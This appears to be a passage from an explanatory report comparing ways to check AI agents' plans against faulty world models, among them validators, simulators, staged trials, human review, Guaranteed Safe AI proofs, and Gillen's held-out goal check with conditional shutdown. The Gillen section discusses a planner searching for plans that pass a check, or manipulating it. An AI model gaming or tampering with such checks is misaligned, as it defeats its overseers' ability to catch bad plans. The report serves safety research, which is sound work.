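2. For a fact that is still unknown, the predictor estimates the probability that it is true and how uncertain that estimate is. It may use only observed facts, so its earlier guesses can't reinforce later ones.
3. If the probability is close to one half or the uncertainty is high, the agent goes and looks. Otherwise, it accepts the prediction for the time being.
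4. The agent discards plans that conflict with the observation or prediction, then moves on to the next unknown fact.
5. A validator tests the best remaining plan using only observed facts and what follows logically from them.

If the predictor assigns a high probability to the fire door being open, the robot can drop a plan that depends on the door being closed. But the validator won't approve a plan to drive through the door until an observation confirms that it is open.

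Qu proves that the chosen plan is feasible with probability at least

1 − (sum of the error rates of the observations).

If the robot makes three observations, each wrong at most 1% of the time, the plan has at least a 97% chance of being feasible, however bad the predictor is. The proof assumes that the starting facts and the rules are correct. It also covers only whether the plan can reach its goal, so the plan could still be worse than the known route. And if a wrong prediction makes the agent discard the best plan, the validator never tests it.

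Qu tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks. The agent succeeded on 98.7% of them, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier agent, a difference of less than one task. Removing parts of the method was more informative. Without the validator, the failure rate rose from 2% to 9%, and the agent replanned twice as often. Without the rule for deciding when to look, the failure rate was 4%. The agent also learned from its failures between rounds of attempts, and before this learning it succeeded only 88% of the time.

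On ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, the method scored 61.4 on familiar kinds of task and 58.6 on unfamiliar ones. An agent that relied on predicted facts without checking them scored 60.1 and 54.8. The gain was larger on unfamiliar tasks, as one would expect if the predictor makes more mistakes there.

Looking takes time and can change the situation, for example when the agent has to open a container to see inside. The agent also can't observe every fact from where it is. The robot, for instance, can't see the far end of the corridor without driving down it. A camera that always mistakes a closed glass door for an open one would have an error rate near 100% for that fact, so the theorem would provide no guarantee.

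### Simulators built by hand

Engineers can also write a simulator from physical equations and a floor plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions hand-built models for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemics.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator can state the conditions under which it is valid, while a learned one depends on how well its training data carry over to new cases. Suppose the robot has to stop before a wall. For speed v, friction coefficient μ and gravitational acceleration g, its braking distance is

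d = v² / (2μg).

A braking robot's stopping distance can be calculated without a learned predictor, using d = v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is its coefficient of friction with the floor, and g is gravitational acceleration. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs about 0.5 metres to stop on a dry floor with μ = 0.4 and about 2 metres on a wet floor with μ = 0.1. A predictor trained only on dry floors might forecast 0.5 metres in both cases. An engineer can see from the equation that the distance depends on friction, and can measure the friction in the corridor.

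Simulators often include parts that engineers have fitted to data. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the paddle's soft rubber was the hardest part to model. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had a guaranteed limit on the approximation's error. If engineers fit such a part to the same log used to train the predictor, the simulator and the predictor can make the same mistakes.

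A simulator gives better evidence if the planner doesn't use it to search for plans, because a wide search would also find plans that exploit the simulator's errors. The main drawback is the work of building the simulator and keeping it up to date. It also can't reveal hazards that are missing from the floor plan it was built from, such as a lift shaft.

### Small and reversible trials

A trial in the real corridor needs no model of what will happen. Engineers can limit the damage by dividing the action into stages. The robot might first drive to the fire door and back, then go through it without a parcel, and only then make a delivery. A software agent can first try a command on a copy of the data.

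A run of successes is weaker evidence against rare failures than it may seem. If an action fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. Thirty successes in a row therefore rule out failure rates above about 10% with 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300.

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of the same clean record, so with 95% confidence the record only rules out rates above about three per million miles. They also warn that their conclusion may stop being valid if, for instance, other drivers get used to autonomous cars and drive more aggressively around them.

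Trials are safer if a trusted backup can take over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which an advanced controller runs only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. The delivery robot could continue down the corridor as long as it could still reverse out. The engineers would need to check only a couple of steps ahead, but would need a reliable way to tell whether reversing would work. Staged trials can take the robot to the edge of a lift shaft, but they can't safely test driving over it.

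### Human review

A person can review either the steps of a plan or its predicted effects, and the two reviews catch different errors. A porter who reads that the robot will open the loading-bay door at ten o'clock may know that lorries arrive then, but would see nothing wrong if shown only the forecast of a 96% chance of delivery. To catch the predictor's errors, engineers can ask reviewers what they think each step will do before showing them the forecast.

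Reviewing an action's predicted effects is more useful when the forecast is right but the scoring rule is flawed, because a reviewer can reject the action for a harmful side effect that the rule doesn't penalize.

Some plans are too long for human reviewers to understand. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan with 1,729 steps. A person would probably lose track of such a plan, though a validator can check it easily. Human review is also slow. At two minutes each, 1,000 plans would take about 33 hours, so engineers may want to reserve human review for new routes and irreversible actions.

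### Proofs relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger evidence than tests can provide. They call their approach "guaranteed safe AI", and it has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't

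For the delivery robot, the world model might describe the building, the robot's brakes and how fast people walk. The specification might be that the robot never hits anyone. A simulator tests one situation at a time, but a proof can cover every situation the world model allows.

The proof shows that the plan is safe if the world model is right. If the model wrongly gives the corridor a solid floor, the verifier can correctly prove from it that the robot will cross safely, and the robot can still fall down the shaft. When the world model is itself a learned predictor, the proof establishes only what that predictor implies, so the engineers who doubted the predictor's forecast about the corridor would have the same reason to doubt the proof.

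Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. Engineers can't get ε from the proof, so they have to estimate it from other evidence.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification usually won't provide strong guarantees outside software. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of written rules, he writes, and nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive such guarantees. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the spacecraft would land successfully.

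*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every proof is about a model of the world, but argues that an inexact model is good enough if it includes everything that could really happen. A model in which the temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct whether the real temperature is 20 or 45. People can also read an explicit model, dispute its assumptions and test them. While the system runs, a monitor can compare sensor readings with the model and switch to a backup if they disagree. The paper adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that Guaranteed Safe AI makes them visible.

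Stating assumptions explicitly helps when somebody can check them. An auditor who reads that a corridor is assumed to have a solid floor can send someone to look, but nobody can easily find that assumption among a neural network's parameters. The auditor may still accept a false assumption because it looks obvious, and a monitor might detect a missing floor too late.

Broadening the model to allow for unknown hazards makes it safer but less useful. If the model allows for a hole in any floor that nobody has inspected, the verifier can approve only routes that avoid those floors. One participant in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that models can be both broad enough to be correct and narrow enough to be useful, but thought monitoring was an excellent idea. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*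 that the biological modelling some of these proposals need is far beyond the state of the art.

The response limits the approach to well-understood settings such as power grids and supply chains, and doesn't recommend it for chatbots or for cases where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. So engineers might prove something useful about the robot's brakes, but probably not about whether a porter will hold a door open.

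The approach is expensive because verification has required highly specialized work even for fairly simple software. AI systems are making proofs much easier to find, but engineers still have to show that the world model matches the building. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work on such methods through its Safeguarded AI programme.

### Holding back part of the goal

Jeremy Gillen, in *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, proposes a check for badly specified goals. Machine-learning researchers often keep some data out of training and test the finished model on them, which usually exposes a model that has only fitted quirks of its training data. Gillen suggests a similar test for goals, in which designers describe what they want in more detail than they think necessary, give the planner only part of the description, and check the finished plan against the rest.

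In his example, the stated goal is that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The held-out conditions include the following:

- The building's energy, water and gas use stays normal.
- There are no loud noises in the house.
- The number of people in the house stays the same.
- Everyone nearby spends about as much money as usual.
- The plan uses the kettle in the kitchen and the coffee in the cupboard.

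Suppose the planner considers three plans. In the third, the kettle has a damaged cable that the predictor doesn't know about.

| Plan | Forecast for the stated goal | Forecast for the held-out conditions | Result of the check | What would really happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil the kettle | Hot coffee | All met | Pass | Hot coffee |
| Pay a café £500 to rush a cup over | Hot coffee | Too much money spent, an extra person in the house | Fail | Hot coffee for £500 |
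| Boil the kettle with the damaged cable | Hot coffee | All met | Pass | A fire |

The check catches the café plan because the designers left cost out of the stated goal. It misses the fire because it uses the same predictor as the planner. In Gillen's notation, the planner searches for a plan p that achieves the goal g according to the world model WM. The check then computes WM(p, q), using the same world model to predict whether p meets the held-out conditions q.

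The check can still catch some of the predictor's errors. Suppose the predictor wrongly forecasts that microwaving a sealed can is a quick way to make coffee, but correctly forecasts a loud bang. The plan then fails the check because of the noise. The planner searched for plans that were forecast to make coffee, not for plans that were forecast to be quiet, so the search is less likely to have biased the noise forecast. This protection disappears if the designers keep revising the stated goal until a plan passes, which Gillen compares to training on the test data.

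It also disappears if the planner has information about the check, because it may then search for plans that pass. Gillen therefore suggests giving the agent a conditional goal: pursue g if g is correctly specified, and otherwise shut down. To decide which applies, the agent works out what plan it would make if g were its only goal and it had no information about the check, then tests that plan. As a further precaution, designers assign shutting down a higher utility than continuing, so that if the agent does manipulate the test, it will make the plan fail the test.

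One commenter objected that the check would also block clever plans, since people call an unexpected solution clever when they like the result and an exploit when they don't. Gillen replied that an exploit takes advantage of a difference between the stated goal and the real one, and that the held-out conditions should contain only things people really want. The commenter answered that some conditions describe what people expect a solution to look like. The kettle condition, for example, would rule out a good coffee machine. Gillen agreed that his proposal might contain too many conditions of this kind.

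The same commenter said there is no problem if a person sees and understands the plan before the agent acts. Gillen agreed with the comment as a whole. The held-out check is therefore most useful for plans that people can't review in full. The commenter also thought that after a failed check, the organization should find out why the goal was wrong instead of just trying again.

Another commenter doubted that an agent could believe it has no influence over the check, because that belief would be false. Gillen replied that the agent would know it could interfere but wouldn't want to, just as people don't tamper with their own medical tests, since they need the results to decide what to do. The commenter answered that an accurate result helps the agent only if it already wants what people want. Gillen said the conditional goal is designed to make the result useful to the agent even if g is badly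 specified. The design depends on the agent treating "g is correctly specified" as a fact it can discover but not change. Gillen admitted that building such a belief into an advanced AI system could be very difficult.

### Actions that nobody can try

Some actions could do so much permanent damage that engineers can't test them directly. Suppose the robot delivers 0.20 more parcels per trip on the shortcut than on the known route, and losing the robot would be as bad as 10,000 failed deliveries. The shortcut is worth taking only if the chance of losing the robot is below 0.20/10,000, or 1 in 50,000 per trip. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 trips without a loss. If the risk were exactly 1 in 50,000, engineers would lose three robots on average over that many trips.

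The engineers could abstain and keep the robot on the known route. This is reasonable if that route is tolerable, though the robot may never find a better one. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving isn't safe, so the designers have to prepare a safe fallback in advance.

Indirect evidence may be enough to evaluate an action without taking it. An engineer can inspect the floor a robot would cross, study similar robots elsewhere, or test a deletion command on a copy. Bridges became safer without engineers having to test every new one until it collapsed. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

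Engineers can estimate the risk of a disaster by breaking it down into the failures that would cause it, a method called fault-tree analysis. Suppose a robot falls down a shaft only if the gate across the shaft is open and the robot's floor sensor fails. If the gate is open on one trip in 100, the sensor fails on one in 1,000, and the two are independent, the risk is 1 in 100,000 per trip, half of an acceptable limit of 1 in 50,000. But if a power cut can open the gate and disable the sensor together, the risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 50 times the limit. The estimate depends on knowing every way the robot could fall and how the causes are connected.

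Someone has to decide whether to accept any risk that remains. A statement of that risk should give the probability, the harm and the number of times the agent will act, since small risks add up over many actions. The probability must come from evidence other than the forecast in doubt. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society should ideally set the limits on acceptable risk through collective deliberation. When nobody can support a probability with evidence, the possible harm is severe and a safe fallback exists, abstaining is usually the better choice.

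### The checks compared

| Check | Errors it can catch | What it relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based validator | Steps that break a written rule, and plans that miss the goal | Correct rules and starting facts | Writing and testing the rules |
| Active Epistemic Control | False predictions about facts the plan needs | Accurate sensors and correct rules | Time spent observing, and good plans discarded by mistake |
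| Hand-built simulator | Forecasts that conflict with known physics or the floor plan | Equations and measurements that fit the new setting | Building and updating the simulator |
| Small or reversible trial | Errors that appear at the stage and scale tested | Similar conditions later, and a working way back | Time, and damage from failed trials |
| Human review | Hazards and side effects that the reviewer recognizes | The reviewer's knowledge and understanding of the plan | The reviewer's time |
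| Proof relative to a world model | Any violation of the specification that the model allows | The world model and the specification | Expert modelling, and good plans that nobody can prove safe |
| Held-out goal check | Plans that meet the stated goal in an unwanted way, and some false forecasts | The agent's own predictor, and a planner that doesn't try to pass the check | Writing extra conditions, and good plans rejected |
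| Indirect evidence about an untried action | Hazards that people can find without taking the action | A sound link between the evidence and the action | Inspections, copies and expert analysis |
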